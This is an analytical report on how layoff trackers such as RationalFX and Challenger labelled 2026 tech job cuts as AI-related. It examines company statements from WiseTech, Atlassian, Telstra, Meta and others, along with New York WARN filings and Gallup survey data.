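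More than 590 employees, over half of WiseTech's technical staff in Australia, signed a petition for fair redundancy pay, transparency and genuine consultation. Professionals Australia said its members feared that WiseTech was replacing experienced engineers with unproven technology, though they did not oppose AI itself. A WiseTech spokesperson said the company had consulted staff in phases and that the programme was "not a cost cutting exercise". In February, however, WiseTech had promised investors a "structurally lower cost base".

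WiseTech delivered 1,827 product enhancements in the year to June, nearly 50% more than the year before, but 1,060 of them came in the first half, before it announced the AI programme. The second-half total of 767 was 28% lower, though still about a quarter above the average half-year in the previous financial year. The drop doesn't prove that WiseTech cut too many jobs, because enhancements vary in size and the restructuring must have disrupted work, but it does mean that the company can't credit the record year to its smaller workforce. At its annual meeting in November, WiseTech hoped to beat its earnings forecast, according to The Queenslander's *Tech billionaire upbeat as firm moves past turbulence* (2026).

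### Atlassian: paying for AI and needing different skills

On 11 March, the project management software company Atlassian announced that it would cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Almost 500 of the jobs were in Australia, according to Information Age's *Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs to invest more in AI*. Mike Cannon-Brookes, the co-founder and chief executive, explained the decision in a letter to staff, which the company published (Atlassian, 2026).

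Cannon-Brookes's main explanation was that Atlassian was cutting jobs "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales", and to become consistently profitable sooner. The cuts were clearly meant to free up money, but only partly for AI. Atlassian would have needed money for enterprise sales, meaning sales to large organisations, in any case. Cannon-Brookes did not say how the savings would be split between the two, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many of the 1,600 job cuts funded AI.

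Cannon-Brookes separately answered the question "Is AI replacing these roles?" He said Atlassian's approach was not "AI replaces people", but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI did not change the skills the company needed or the number of roles in some areas.

That answer makes two claims with different consequences for jobs. If AI changes only the skills Atlassian needs, the company may replace one engineer with another without reducing its headcount. If AI reduces the number of roles, Atlassian needs fewer people, which could be because AI has already replaced some workers or because the company anticipates that it will. Cannon-Brookes gave no numbers for either claim and called the change "primarily about adaptation". RationalFX's description, a shift towards "AI-assisted operations", covers what he said about skills and roles but omits the financial reasons, which he put first.

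Atlassian's earlier statements make it less likely that AI replaced workers on a large scale. When it cut customer service jobs in 2025, it said the roles were "not being replaced by AI" and that customers mainly needed less help, according to HR Leader. In October 2025, Cannon-Brookes predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). He may have changed his mind in the five months before the layoffs, since AI coding tools were improving quickly, or he may still have expected to hire more engineers later, with different skills.

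Atlassian had another reason to cut costs because its shares had lost more than half their value since January, amid the "SaaSpocalypse" fears that had also worried Oracle's investors. AI may therefore have contributed to the cuts by frightening shareholders, without doing any Atlassian employee's work. Lee's rule for Layoffs.fyi would include such a case as a response to market disruption. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also mentioned a wider slowdown after the pandemic, which would have been a reason to cut costs even without AI.

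Atlassian expected the restructuring to cost up to $236 million, including the cost of reducing office space, or nearly $150,000 for each job cut. It would therefore have to spend a good deal before the cuts freed up any money to invest. It also announced that its chief technology officer would step down on 31 March and that two executives it described as "next generation AI talent" would share the role, which fits a company changing its mix of skills.

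### Telstra: the company said AI was not replacing anyone

Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company, is the weakest case for an AI label. RationalFX's figure of 650 combines two proposals from February. Telstra proposed to cut 442 of its own roles, and its data and AI joint venture with the consultancy Accenture proposed to cut 209, for a total of 651.

Most of the 442 came from the division that serves businesses and governments. Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India* reported that Telstra planned to make 631 roles there redundant by 30 June, while the Indian IT company Infosys would create 254 roles in Australia and Telstra would create ten. The net loss is 367 roles, which matches the figure in *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026), a statement by the communications workers' union (CWU). The other 75 were presumably elsewhere in Telstra, where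 it wanted to remove duplicated work. The 442 is therefore net of the jobs that would move to Infosys, and more than 442 people's Telstra jobs would end.

A Telstra spokesperson told Information Age that the company had not proposed that AI replace any of the roles. The spokesperson added that partners such as Infosys would give Telstra access to "their AI capabilities", to simplify its tools and work more efficiently. RationalFX nevertheless listed Telstra among the companies that had "explicitly framed" their cuts as a shift to AI-assisted operations.

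The union agreed with Telstra on this point, although it opposed the cuts. "This isn't about AI taking people's jobs," it wrote, and accused Telstra of sending the work abroad. The union had raised AI in earlier disputes. When Telstra cut 550 jobs in July 2025, the union accused it of using AI as a "smokescreen", according to Information Age's *Telstra says 550 new job cuts not a result of AI*. Their agreement on the role of AI deserves some weight because they disagree about nearly everything else.

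Offshoring explains part of the 650, but it is hard to say how much. The joint venture confirmed that some of its work would move to a team in India and that other roles were no longer needed, but gave no number for either. It is less clear whether the Infosys proposal counts as offshoring, because Telstra was outsourcing the work to a company that was expected to keep 254 of the jobs in Australia. iTnews' *Telstra to outsource up to 442 tech roles to Infosys* quoted a union official who called the plan offshoring "by stealth", arguing that a new Australian subsidiary would merely hide the transfer to a foreign company. The union had reason to describe the plan as harshly as possible, but University of Sydney's *Australia risks losing its corporate brain to offshoring* (2026) also lists Telstra's cuts as an example of offshoring. Outsourcing and offshoring together probably explain most of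 the 650, and the rest seems to come from ordinary reorganisation.

AI was arguably an indirect cause. Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, told investors in May 2025 that the workforce would probably be smaller by 2030, partly because of AI, and the partners may use AI to do the transferred work with fewer people. But Brady's forecast covered five years and, like Jassy's at Amazon, is a poor basis for labelling particular cuts.

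Telstra later confirmed that the joint venture had cut about 200 jobs after consultation, and said some staff might still find other work at Telstra, Accenture or another company. Information Age's *Telstra International cutting jobs amid AI push* reports that Telstra then proposed about 160 more cuts at its international arm and would move some of the arm's work to Accenture. Only eight of those roles were in Australia. The head of the international arm told staff that automation and AI would reduce "manual steps", but Telstra again said it was not proposing to replace any roles with AI. This denial is harder to accept, since removing manual steps often reduces the number of people needed.

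### How Telstra's label probably changed

RationalFX does not seem to have counted Telstra's cuts as AI layoffs at first, though it almost certainly included them in its March layoff tally. That tally listed 2,650 layoffs in Australia, according to Inshorts' *Which countries saw the most tech layoffs since the start of 2026?* (2026), and WiseTech's 2,000 plus Telstra's 650 is exactly that number. The increase to 4,450 in April exactly matches Atlassian's 1,600 plus Envato's 200.

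The March AI count cannot have included Telstra, because the company list leaves room for only 40 more layoffs. TechTrends' *Tech Companies Laying Off Employees in 2026* (2026) printed the same list. Unless one of the published March figures was wrong, RationalFX must have added the AI label to Telstra between 9 March and early April.

This is an inference from the totals, and RationalFX gave no reason for the change. It may have overlooked Telstra in March and corrected the omission later, or it may have followed the press. Information Age wrote in its 12 March article on Atlassian that an increasing focus on AI had been linked to job losses at Telstra, WiseTech, the Commonwealth Bank and Block, though it had reported denials from Telstra and the bank in February. Headlines about job cuts at Telstra's "AI joint venture" could also have misled whoever compiled the data, although "AI" there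 refers to what the staff were building.

Restoring the March label would lower the worldwide AI share only to 47.1%, but it would lower Australia's share from 100% to 85%. RationalFX could then no longer have written "every single one" about the Australian layoffs.

### Envato: AI as one of three investments

Envato, a Melbourne marketplace for templates, graphics and other design material, announced its cuts in early March. Its chief executive, Hichame Assi, wrote that it was removing layers of management and forming smaller teams. It was also lowering costs "to ensure we can invest further in product, marketing and AI", as quoted by Hanson in *Envato slashes headcount by 30% amid AI ramp up*. The savings were therefore meant partly to fund AI, but Assi listed it last, after product and marketing. His explanation about management layers and smaller teams closely resembles the one Amazon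 gave for its January cuts, to which RationalFX did not apply the AI label.

The figure of 200 is also a maximum. According to LayoffCheck's *Envato Layoffs*, Envato planned up to 200 redundancies, redeployments and role changes among about 600 staff in Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and the United States. Some of the 200 people RationalFX counted may therefore have kept a job at the company.

Envato's owner, the image library Shutterstock, had its own financial problems. Shutterstock (2026) reported in April that its content business had started the year more slowly than expected amid "ongoing industry headwinds". By August its planned merger had collapsed, an interim chief executive was in charge, and the company was cutting costs further. Companies that sell images may be struggling partly because customers generate their own pictures with AI. AI would then be an indirect cause of Envato's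 cuts, though a different one from the investment Assi described.

### Where the jobs were

RationalFX assigned each layoff to the company's home country. It called Australia the "hardest-hit country" outside North America, but most of the 4,450 jobs it counted there were probably in other countries.

| Company | Layoffs counted | Jobs in Australia | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiseTech Global | 2,000 | About 190 in the first round, more to follow | About 1,200 cut worldwide by 30 June |
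| Atlassian | 1,600 | Almost 500 | Staff notified on 11 March, with consultation in some countries |
| Telstra | 650 | About 650 | About 200 joint-venture cuts confirmed |
| Envato | 200 | Part of the total, number not public | Up to 200 redundancies, redeployments and role changes |

WiseTech's figure is the least certain, because the 190 is the union's estimate and the company declined to confirm it. The petition gives a rough upper limit. If 590 people were more than half of WiseTech's technical staff in Australia, there were fewer than 1,180 in total, and cutting half would remove fewer than 590. The AI programme saved $34 million a year by cutting 1,200 roles, or about $28,000 per role, which suggests that many of the jobs were in countries with lower pay. The saving per role is low partly because WiseTech records about half of its development spending as an investment rather than an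 immediate cost, but even twice that amount would be low for a software developer in Sydney.

The known job cuts in Australia at WiseTech, Atlassian and Telstra total about 1,300. Including the upper limit for WiseTech's technical staff and all 200 jobs at Envato raises the total to about 1,900, and some WiseTech customer service jobs might add to that. On these figures, between 30% and 43% of the layoffs that RationalFX assigned to Australia were in Australia.

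Judging by the companies' stated reasons, the AI label fits WiseTech best, because it was the only one of the four that said AI was taking over much of its employees' work. If RationalFX had kept that label and dropped the other three, the share of tech layoffs attributed to AI worldwide would have been 44.8%. Among companies other than Oracle, the share would have fallen from 23.2% to 18.6%.

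## Pinterest, eBay, Livspace and Meta: whether similar cases got the same label

Four companies outside Australia help test whether RationalFX was following a rule. Its March edition attributed 1,000 layoffs at Livspace, 800 at eBay and 675 at Pinterest to AI, but none of the 1,500 it recorded at Meta. Meta's total reached 2,200 in April. If RationalFX kept its March labels, at most 950 of Meta's layoffs can be in the AI count.

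### Livspace: AI was doing the work

Livspace designs and fits home interiors. In February it confirmed that it had laid off about 1,000 people in design, sales, operations and marketing, or 12% of its staff, according to People Matters' *KKR-backed Livspace lays off around 1,000 employees; co-founder Saurabh Jain quits* (2026). A spokesperson said that "intelligent systems" now handled many tasks that employees used to do manually. The spokesperson thus claimed more plainly than Dorsey did at Block that such systems had replaced workers.

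Livspace said it had tested and introduced its AI systems over the previous six months and had phased out jobs as it went. That order supports its claim that AI was already doing the work, since a company anticipating what AI might do would have cut the jobs first. But Livspace published no figures on how much work the systems did, so outsiders can't check the claim.

In *Livspace lays off 1,000 employees amid co-founder exit and AI shift*, Upadhyay doubted that AI was the only reason for the layoffs, because the company had raised no outside money for four years and had no clear path to profit. In the year to March 2025, its revenue rose 23% and its loss shrank from 4.16 billion rupees to 2.42 billion. But a company that still loses money has a reason to cut staff even as its finances improve, and Livspace had cut staff in 2020 and 2023 without citing AI agents.

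The number of Livspace layoffs is less certain than the reason for them. Upadhyay noted a report by the news site Moneycontrol that the cuts could reach 25% of staff, about twice what Livspace admitted. Because the company cut the jobs gradually, some of the 1,000 employees may have left in late 2025, before the tally begins. RationalFX listed Livspace under Singapore in the release that ITEdgeNews published, although the company is based in Bengaluru.

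### Pinterest: moving money to AI roles

The social media company Pinterest listed three aims for its restructuring in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing to the US securities regulator: moving resources to "AI-focused roles and teams", giving priority to AI-powered products, and speeding up changes to its sales approach. Pinterest did not claim that AI had taken over anyone's work. It expected to employ fewer people "in the near term" and to reinvest in areas it wanted to develop.

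That is mostly funding, although the money was meant for employees with different skills as well as computers. Atlassian gave a similar explanation six weeks later. The third aim, changing how Pinterest sells advertising, doesn't depend on AI, so Pinterest may have cut some of the 675 jobs for reasons that had little to do with AI.

Pinterest never published the figure of 675. It said only that the cuts would affect "less than 15%" of its workforce. eWeek's *Pinterest Layoffs Driven by AI Restructuring* gives a headcount of 4,500 for the previous spring, and 15% of that is 675, so somebody probably multiplied the upper limit by an old headcount. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut ‘Less Than 15%’ of Staff Amid AI Push*, Pinterest had grown to 5,205 employees by the end of September 2025, which puts the limit just under 780. ChannelNews' *AI Sparks Massive Layoffs In the Profitable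 Tech Sector* (2026) reported that RationalFX had used 677 in February, so RationalFX may have had another source and changed the figure later.

Pinterest listed AI first among its reasons for the layoffs, but its shares fell by as much as about 10% on the news. That counts against Savisheva's view that investors reward such explanations.

### eBay: no mention of AI

On 26 February, the day of Block's announcement, eBay said it would cut about 800 jobs, or 6% of its staff. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *EBay Is Laying Off About 800 Workers, 6% of Global Workforce* (2026), the company said it was reinvesting across the business and aligning its structure with its "strategic priorities". It did not mention AI. A spokesperson said eBay chose the cuts based on the needs of its operating model, duplicated work and future priorities, according to Tech Newsday's *eBay cutting 800 jobs amid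 strategic realignment* (2026).

Chief executive Jamie Iannone had told analysts that month that eBay's priorities included sales between private individuals and sales of used or refurbished goods, Retail Dive reported. eBay had also just agreed to buy Depop, an app for second-hand clothes, for about $1.2 billion. In the April release on IT Edge News, TradingPlatforms described the layoffs as a restructuring "in the wake of" that purchase.

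The Depop purchase probably explains less than that suggests. On an earnings call on 29 April, eBay (2026) said the purchase was still pending, so the February layoffs could not have removed jobs that overlapped with those of newly acquired Depop staff. eBay also didn't need the savings to pay for the deal, since it held $5.1 billion in cash and investments at the end of March. The layoffs may instead have continued an earlier pattern, as eBay had cut about 500 jobs in early 2023 and 1,000 in early 2024, according to People Matters.

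Other sources added AI to the explanation. People Matters, citing media reports, wrote that eBay was restructuring to focus on its priorities and on AI investments. The record from the EU agency Eurofound, *eBay, Internal restructuring in World* (2026), attributes the cuts to a realignment towards "future priorities such as artificial intelligence" and Depop. That may be a fair guess at eBay's priorities, but eBay's statement named neither AI nor Depop.

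RationalFX appears to have relied on eBay's spending on AI. In its account of the March edition, TechTrends justified including the company by citing its heavy investment in AI for product listings, pricing and customer service. eBay has made that investment, and Iannone said on the April call that sellers had created roughly 500 million listings with its AI tools. But sellers, who are eBay's customers, used to write those listings themselves, so a tool that saves them time doesn't remove an eBay employee's job. AI in customer service could remove eBay jobs, but the company gave no sign that it was behind these cuts.

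### Meta: slow headset sales, then no reason at all

Meta began its first round on 13 January, cutting more than 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026) reported that the cuts would affect roughly 10% of about 15,000 employees, which is probably the source of the 1,500 figure.

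In KTVU's *Meta cuts over 1,000 jobs in major metaverse retreat* (2026), a spokesperson said Meta was moving investment from the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds, to wearables, and would reinvest the savings in wearables. The statement does not mention AI. But in December, a spokesperson had described the same shift as one towards "AI glasses and wearables" (Fortune, 2025). Whether Meta named AI therefore depends on which statement the person compiling the layoff data reads.

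Meta's executives linked the cuts to slow growth in virtual reality. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told the journalist Alex Heath in Davos that it was "growing less quickly than we hoped" and that Meta wanted its investment to be the right size (Heath, 2026). In a memo quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Starts Cutting Jobs, Signaling a Broader Shift in Strategy*, he wrote that teams were moving "almost exclusively to mobile", where there were more potential users. Susan Li, the finance chief, told analysts that Meta would spend much less on virtual reality in the near term and more on smart glasses, Storyboard18 reported. The cuts therefore count as funding for AI only if smart glasses count as AI. A company whose headsets sold badly would make the same changes with or without AI.

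The second round began on 25 March and affected up to 700 people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is laying off hundreds of staff across multiple divisions* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cuts hundreds more jobs across Reality Labs, recruiting, and sales* (2026) linked the round to Meta's rapidly growing AI spending, but Meta said only that its teams "regularly restructure" to meet their goals.

In its report on 2025, published in January by Africa Eye Report, RationalFX presented Meta's 1,500 January cuts as a continuation of the year's AI layoffs, but by March it had left them off its AI list. TradingPlatforms counted 900 of about 2,400 Meta layoffs as AI-related in mid-April, according to Oman Observer. The other 1,500 match the January round, so TradingPlatforms seems to have labelled the later cuts, and RationalFX may have done the same with its 700. If so, both publishers attributed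 to AI the round for which Meta gave no reason, but not the January round, which Meta had at least once connected to AI products.

### Trying two rules

The table sets out what each company said, with Meta's two rounds listed separately:

| Layoffs | Stated reason | Meaning of "AI" | RationalFX's label by April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livspace, 1,000 | AI systems now do tasks that staff did manually | Replacement | AI |
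| Pinterest, 675 | Resources moving to AI roles and products, and a new approach to sales | Mostly funding | AI |
| eBay, 800 | Strategic priorities, duplicated work | None | AI |
| Meta in January, 1,500 | Less investment in virtual reality, more in wearables | None, or funding if smart glasses count | Not AI |
| Meta in March, 700 | Routine restructuring | None | Unclear, possibly AI |

One possible rule is to attribute a layoff to AI if the company named AI when explaining it. This rule matches RationalFX's labels for Livspace and Pinterest, and for Meta's January round if the compiler uses the January statement, but not for eBay. Had RationalFX applied it to these companies, the AI count would have excluded eBay's 800 layoffs and the AI share would have been 46.9%, or slightly less if the count includes Meta's March round.

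If the rule also counted what journalists wrote, as Lee does at Layoffs.fyi, it would include eBay again. But it would also include Meta's January cuts, which Bloomberg described as a shift towards AI wearables, so it would get Meta wrong instead of eBay.

RationalFX may instead have counted layoffs at any company investing in AI. That rule would cover eBay, Livspace and Pinterest, and it fits the reason TechTrends gave for eBay. But it fits Meta badly, since the company was putting more than $100 billion into AI infrastructure, according to RationalFX's analyst, Cohen. Counting all 2,200 Meta layoffs would have raised the AI share to between 49.5% and 50.7%, depending on how many of them RationalFX had already included. The rule would also have added Amazon's 16,000 layoffs.

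| Layoffs | RationalFX's label | If the company named AI | If the company is investing in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livspace | AI | AI | AI |
| Pinterest | AI | AI | AI |
| eBay | AI | Not AI (wrong) | AI |
| Meta in January | Not AI | Not AI, but AI on the December statement | AI (wrong) |
| Meta in March | Unclear | Not AI | AI |

A more complicated rule fits eBay and Meta, but not Amazon or Salesforce. RationalFX could have attributed layoffs to AI at companies investing in it, unless the company was mainly retreating from a product that had disappointed. That would include eBay, leave out Meta's January round and allow for its March round, which reached recruiting and sales as well as Reality Labs. Amazon's January cuts should also have counted, because it was investing heavily in AI and was not retreating from a product. RationalFX had recorded 1,000 layoffs at Salesforce by February,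 too many to fit into the unidentified 950, yet TradingPlatforms described them as part of a move to focus teams on AI-powered products. Pinterest gave much the same reason for its layoffs, and RationalFX attributed those to AI.

RationalFX more likely decided case by case, perhaps from whichever news report it was using. That could explain eBay's label, since several reports mentioned its AI spending alongside its layoffs. But readers would have seen similar reports about Meta, so the labels are still inconsistent.

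### How Meta's label changed by July

On 23 April, Meta told staff that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, on 20 May. It would also leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, wrote that the cuts would make Meta more efficient and "offset the other investments we're making". She did not name AI there, but Fortune (2026) took her words as a reference to AI spending. That reading is hard to dispute given Meta's record investment plans, so the cuts are a reasonable example of layoffs that help fund AI spending.

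Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also suggested that AI might reduce the need for staff. In January he said that one talented person could now complete projects that used to need big teams, according to RTÉ. That remark is about AI replacing staff or being expected to replace them, and Gale did not repeat it when explaining the May cuts.

TradingPlatforms attributed 10,400 Meta layoffs to AI in July, according to Compare the Cloud. That total includes 8,000 from the May round and 900 it had already attributed to AI. The remaining 1,500 match the number it had not attributed to AI in April, so it almost certainly relabelled the January round, much as it did with Amazon's cuts. The change raised its July AI share by about one percentage point.

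After the relabelling, TradingPlatforms' labels for all four companies and Amazon fit the rule about investing in AI. Its July description of AI layoffs included "strategic AI pivots", which is close to stating that rule. The labels became more consistent only because the test became much easier to pass. To explain the Meta figure, Compare the Cloud said the company had wound down its metaverse commitments "to fund AI infrastructure", but Meta had said in January that it would spend the savings from Reality Labs on wearables.

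## Other measures of AI's part in layoffs

Like RationalFX and TradingPlatforms, the American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted layoffs in early 2026. Employers pay outplacement firms to help dismissed staff find new work. Challenger's published totals of announced job cuts go back to 1989, and it has recorded AI as a reason since 2023.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) came out on 2 April, the day after RationalFX's tally ended. The firm counted 217,362 job cuts by US-based employers in the first quarter, 52,050 of them in technology. It attributed 27,645 cuts to AI, or 12.7% of all cuts.

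That share is far below RationalFX's 47.9%, but it covers cuts in all industries, including airlines, hospitals and schools. Challenger did not break down the AI cuts by industry. If all 27,645 had been in technology, they would have made up 53% of the technology cuts, so Challenger's figures are as consistent with RationalFX's share as with a much lower one.

### One reason for each job

Challenger classifies job cuts by the reasons employers give. The trade magazine Human Resources Director pointed out in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that this is not an independent measure of what caused each cut.

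The firm sorts the cuts into 20 reasons, plus a category for employers that gave none. These 21 figures add up to the total of 217,362, so each job counts under only one reason. Layoffs by an employer that restructures to save money for AI could go under restructuring (37,916 cuts), cost-cutting (15,982) or AI, and the firm's report gives no rule for choosing between them. Oracle's dismissal emails suggest that its layoffs would most naturally go under restructuring.

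Challenger's idea of an AI cut is about as broad as RationalFX's, allowing for jobs cut to fund AI as well as jobs replaced by it. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the March report that companies were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs", and that AI could be seen replacing jobs at technology companies, where it can write code. A month later he said AI was replacing "the money for those roles" whether or not it was replacing the jobs, according to CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), he had also blamed technology's 2025 job losses partly on a decade of over-hiring.

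The firm partly agreed with RationalFX about Amazon, but it attributed only 12,304 cuts to AI in January and February combined, so it cannot have attributed all 16,000 of Amazon's January cuts to AI.

### From 6% to 40% within a year

Challenger's later reports track the AI share through most of 2026. The figures below come from its reports and from CME Group, Human Resources Director and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Rows that cover several months come from subtracting one running total from the next.

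| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All US cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27,645 | 217,362 | 12.7% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 79,278 | 31.5% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6.2% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) shows that the May figure was the highest for any month since the firm began tracking AI. The firm's *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) shows that AI was still the most common reason for cuts in June. By October, AI had almost disappeared as a reason. CFi.CN reported that November's AI cuts were more than 16 times October's, which means that October had at most about 1,300, or 3% of that month's cuts.

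The share's fall in August and recovery in November reflect the timing of large layoffs rather than changes in AI's capabilities. A few large companies account for most of the cuts in any month, and each announcement adds all its job cuts to the count at once. RationalFX's share jumped for the same reason when it added Oracle's layoffs.

The November rise also came from different industries. Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", were now citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026, reposted from The Hill). One of them, Procter & Gamble, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), written for Challenger's firm. A four-year plan thus adds to a single month's figures, much as WiseTech's plan did in RationalFX's tally.

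CME Group warns that announced job cuts can include open positions and withdrawn hiring plans, and that companies may drop the cuts if circumstances change. In early December, new claims for unemployment benefits were at 181,000, the lowest since 1969, even though announced cuts had just risen 71% in a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

Challenger also makes arithmetic mistakes. In March it gave a total of 107,094 AI-related cuts since 2023, but the total that CFi.CN reported for November implies only 99,470 by March. The difference, 7,624, is 7% of January's job cuts, the same share Challenger attributed to AI that month, so the firm seems to have counted January's AI-related cuts twice. The mistake does not affect the figures for 2026 alone.

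### Similar totals, different companies

The layoff trackers count much the same layoffs as RationalFX, so their totals are a closer comparison. Layoffs.fyi's first-quarter total of 71,447 looks close to RationalFX's 78,557. Business Today published the same total on 7 April, for more than 80 companies, and put Oracle's layoffs at around 30,000, including roughly 12,000 in India.

If Layoffs.fyi's total includes that figure for Oracle, the other companies account for about 41,400 layoffs. RationalFX counted 53,303 without Oracle, 29% more. The two totals are close partly because RationalFX used a lower estimate for Oracle, which offset its higher count for the other companies.

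Another tracker, SkillSyncer, counted far more layoffs than either. Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026), a chart based on SkillSyncer's data, gives 28,683 layoffs for January, 20,138 for February and 49,802 for March, which add up to 98,623. SkillSyncer collects layoffs from company announcements, regulatory filings, news outlets and LinkedIn, and leaves out any for which it has only a percentage.

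| Source | First-quarter tech layoffs | Oracle | All other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | 71,447 | about 30,000 | about 41,400 |
| RationalFX | 78,557 | 25,254 | 53,303 |
| SkillSyncer | 98,623 | 30,254 | 68,369 |

SkillSyncer's and RationalFX's figures for Oracle both end in 254. Both apparently combine the same 254 earlier cuts with a round number, 25,000 in one and 30,000 in the other. Those round numbers are the middle and top of TD Cowen's range, so three published totals are probably based on one bank's forecast.

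Challenger did not use the figure of 25,000 layoffs at Oracle. Its March report noted that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs but had released no total, and it counted only 18,720 technology cuts that month. Challenger's first-quarter technology count of 52,050 therefore includes almost no Oracle layoffs, yet it is higher than RationalFX's figure for American companies without Oracle, which is 34,256.

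### Dell

Much of that gap may come from Dell, the computer maker. Challenger wrote that the March technology total of 18,720 came primarily from a workforce reduction at Dell, taken from the company's annual filing. It gave no number for Dell, but "primarily" should mean more than half, or at least 9,361, so a reduction of about 11,000 would fit.

Either number would put Dell third in RationalFX's tally, behind Oracle and Amazon and well ahead of Block. But Dell is not among RationalFX's ten largest entries, the smallest of which is 1,500 layoffs. RationalFX must therefore have counted 1,500 or fewer at Dell, and perhaps none.

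RationalFX may have been right to leave Dell out. An annual filing covers a year that has already ended, and companies usually report their headcount in it, not the number of people they dismissed. If Challenger calculated Dell's reduction from two headcounts, the figure is a net change, like Oracle's fall of 21,000, and many of the Dell employees probably left before January. A tracker that records layoffs when a company announces them would have nothing to record in March.

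Including Dell's 11,000 layoffs would still have changed RationalFX's headline AI share, lowering it to 42.0% if they were not labeled as AI-related and raising it to 54.3% if they were.

Challenger probably counted Dell's cuts under AI. In its March table, only AI, with 15,341 cuts, and closings, with 13,931, are large enough to include more than 9,360 from one employer, and Dell's cuts were a general reduction in staff, not a closing. Unless Challenger split them among several reasons, Dell accounted for most of the AI cuts in its March count and at least a third of those for the whole quarter. Removing 11,000 Dell cuts lowers the AI share of all US job cuts for the quarter from 12.7% to about 8%.

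Challenger has more experience compiling layoff data than RationalFX and no obvious need for a striking percentage. But its AI figure has the same weakness, because one decision about one company can change it by a third.

### What employers tell New York State

Employers explain layoffs in government filings as well as in press statements and earnings calls. Since March 2025, New York State has asked them about automation on its WARN notice. It was the first state to ask companies to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed the idea that January.

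New York employers filing a WARN notice must indicate with a checkbox whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. If they tick it, the state asks them to name the technology, National Law Review reported. The requirement covers businesses with 50 or more employees. According to Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, layoffs that need a notice include those of at least 250 full-time employees, or of at least 25 if they make up a third of a site's workforce. Employers generally have to file 90 days before the layoffs.

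By February 2026, more than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had filed WARN notices and none had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). National Law Review also found that no company had ticked it when the question had been in use for a little over a year.

Zero is a surprisingly low number. Challenger attributed 5% of all job cuts announced in 2025 to AI. If 5% of the companies filing in New York had been in that position, about eight of the 160 would have ticked the box, and the probability that none did would be

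0.95^160 ≈ 0.0003,

or less than one in 3,000. The comparison is rough, because a few large employers account for most of Challenger's AI cuts, and New York's employers are not typical of the country. But it would take a very unusual mix of companies to produce no ticks at all if employers answered the state as freely as they speak to the press.

The wording of the question explains some of the difference. A company that cuts jobs to fund AI can truthfully leave the box unchecked, because no technology has taken over the work. A company that cuts jobs because it expects to automate them could argue that automation has not contributed yet. The question best captures replacement, which may also be what employers least want to admit. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a summary of a WIRED report, mentions the risk to a company's reputation.

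The zero is harder to explain away, though, because the state asks only whether automation "contributed" to the layoffs. An employer can tick the box without believing that AI was the main cause. Either AI had replaced very few people at these companies by early 2026 or some employers answered too narrowly, and the form doesn't show which.

Amazon's empty box at least matches its public denials that AI was behind the vast majority of its cuts.

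### What laid-off workers say

The polling company Gallup surveyed workers rather than employers. In the first quarter of 2026, it asked unemployed American adults whether they were out of work because of a layoff, and 6% said they were. When Gallup asked those people to describe the main reason for their layoff in their own words, only 1% named AI or automation (James and Pendell, 2026, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*).

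Gallup did not offer AI as an option on a list, so workers named it only if they thought of it themselves. The method is limited because workers know little more about a layoff than what their employer tells them. Many gave restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role as the reason, and James and Pendell accept that AI may have influenced some of those decisions without the workers knowing. A person dismissed by Oracle, for example, could have answered "restructuring" even if a coding tool had taken over the work.

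The survey also covers different people from RationalFX's tally. About 20% of the respondents had lost their jobs more than a year earlier, when AI tools were weaker. Gallup missed people who had quickly found new work, because they were no longer unemployed. The survey can have reached very few of the people Oracle laid off on 31 March, the last day of the quarter. Only 13% of respondents had worked in technology, although that is about double the industry's share of employed workers.

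Even so, the survey gives a rough upper limit on the share of laid-off technology workers who blamed AI. A result that rounds to 1% could be as high as 1.5%. If everyone who named AI had worked in technology, they would make up about 12% of the laid-off technology workers. That is far below RationalFX's 47.9%, but the survey measured what workers believed about layoffs over two years or more, while RationalFX counted announcements in a single quarter.

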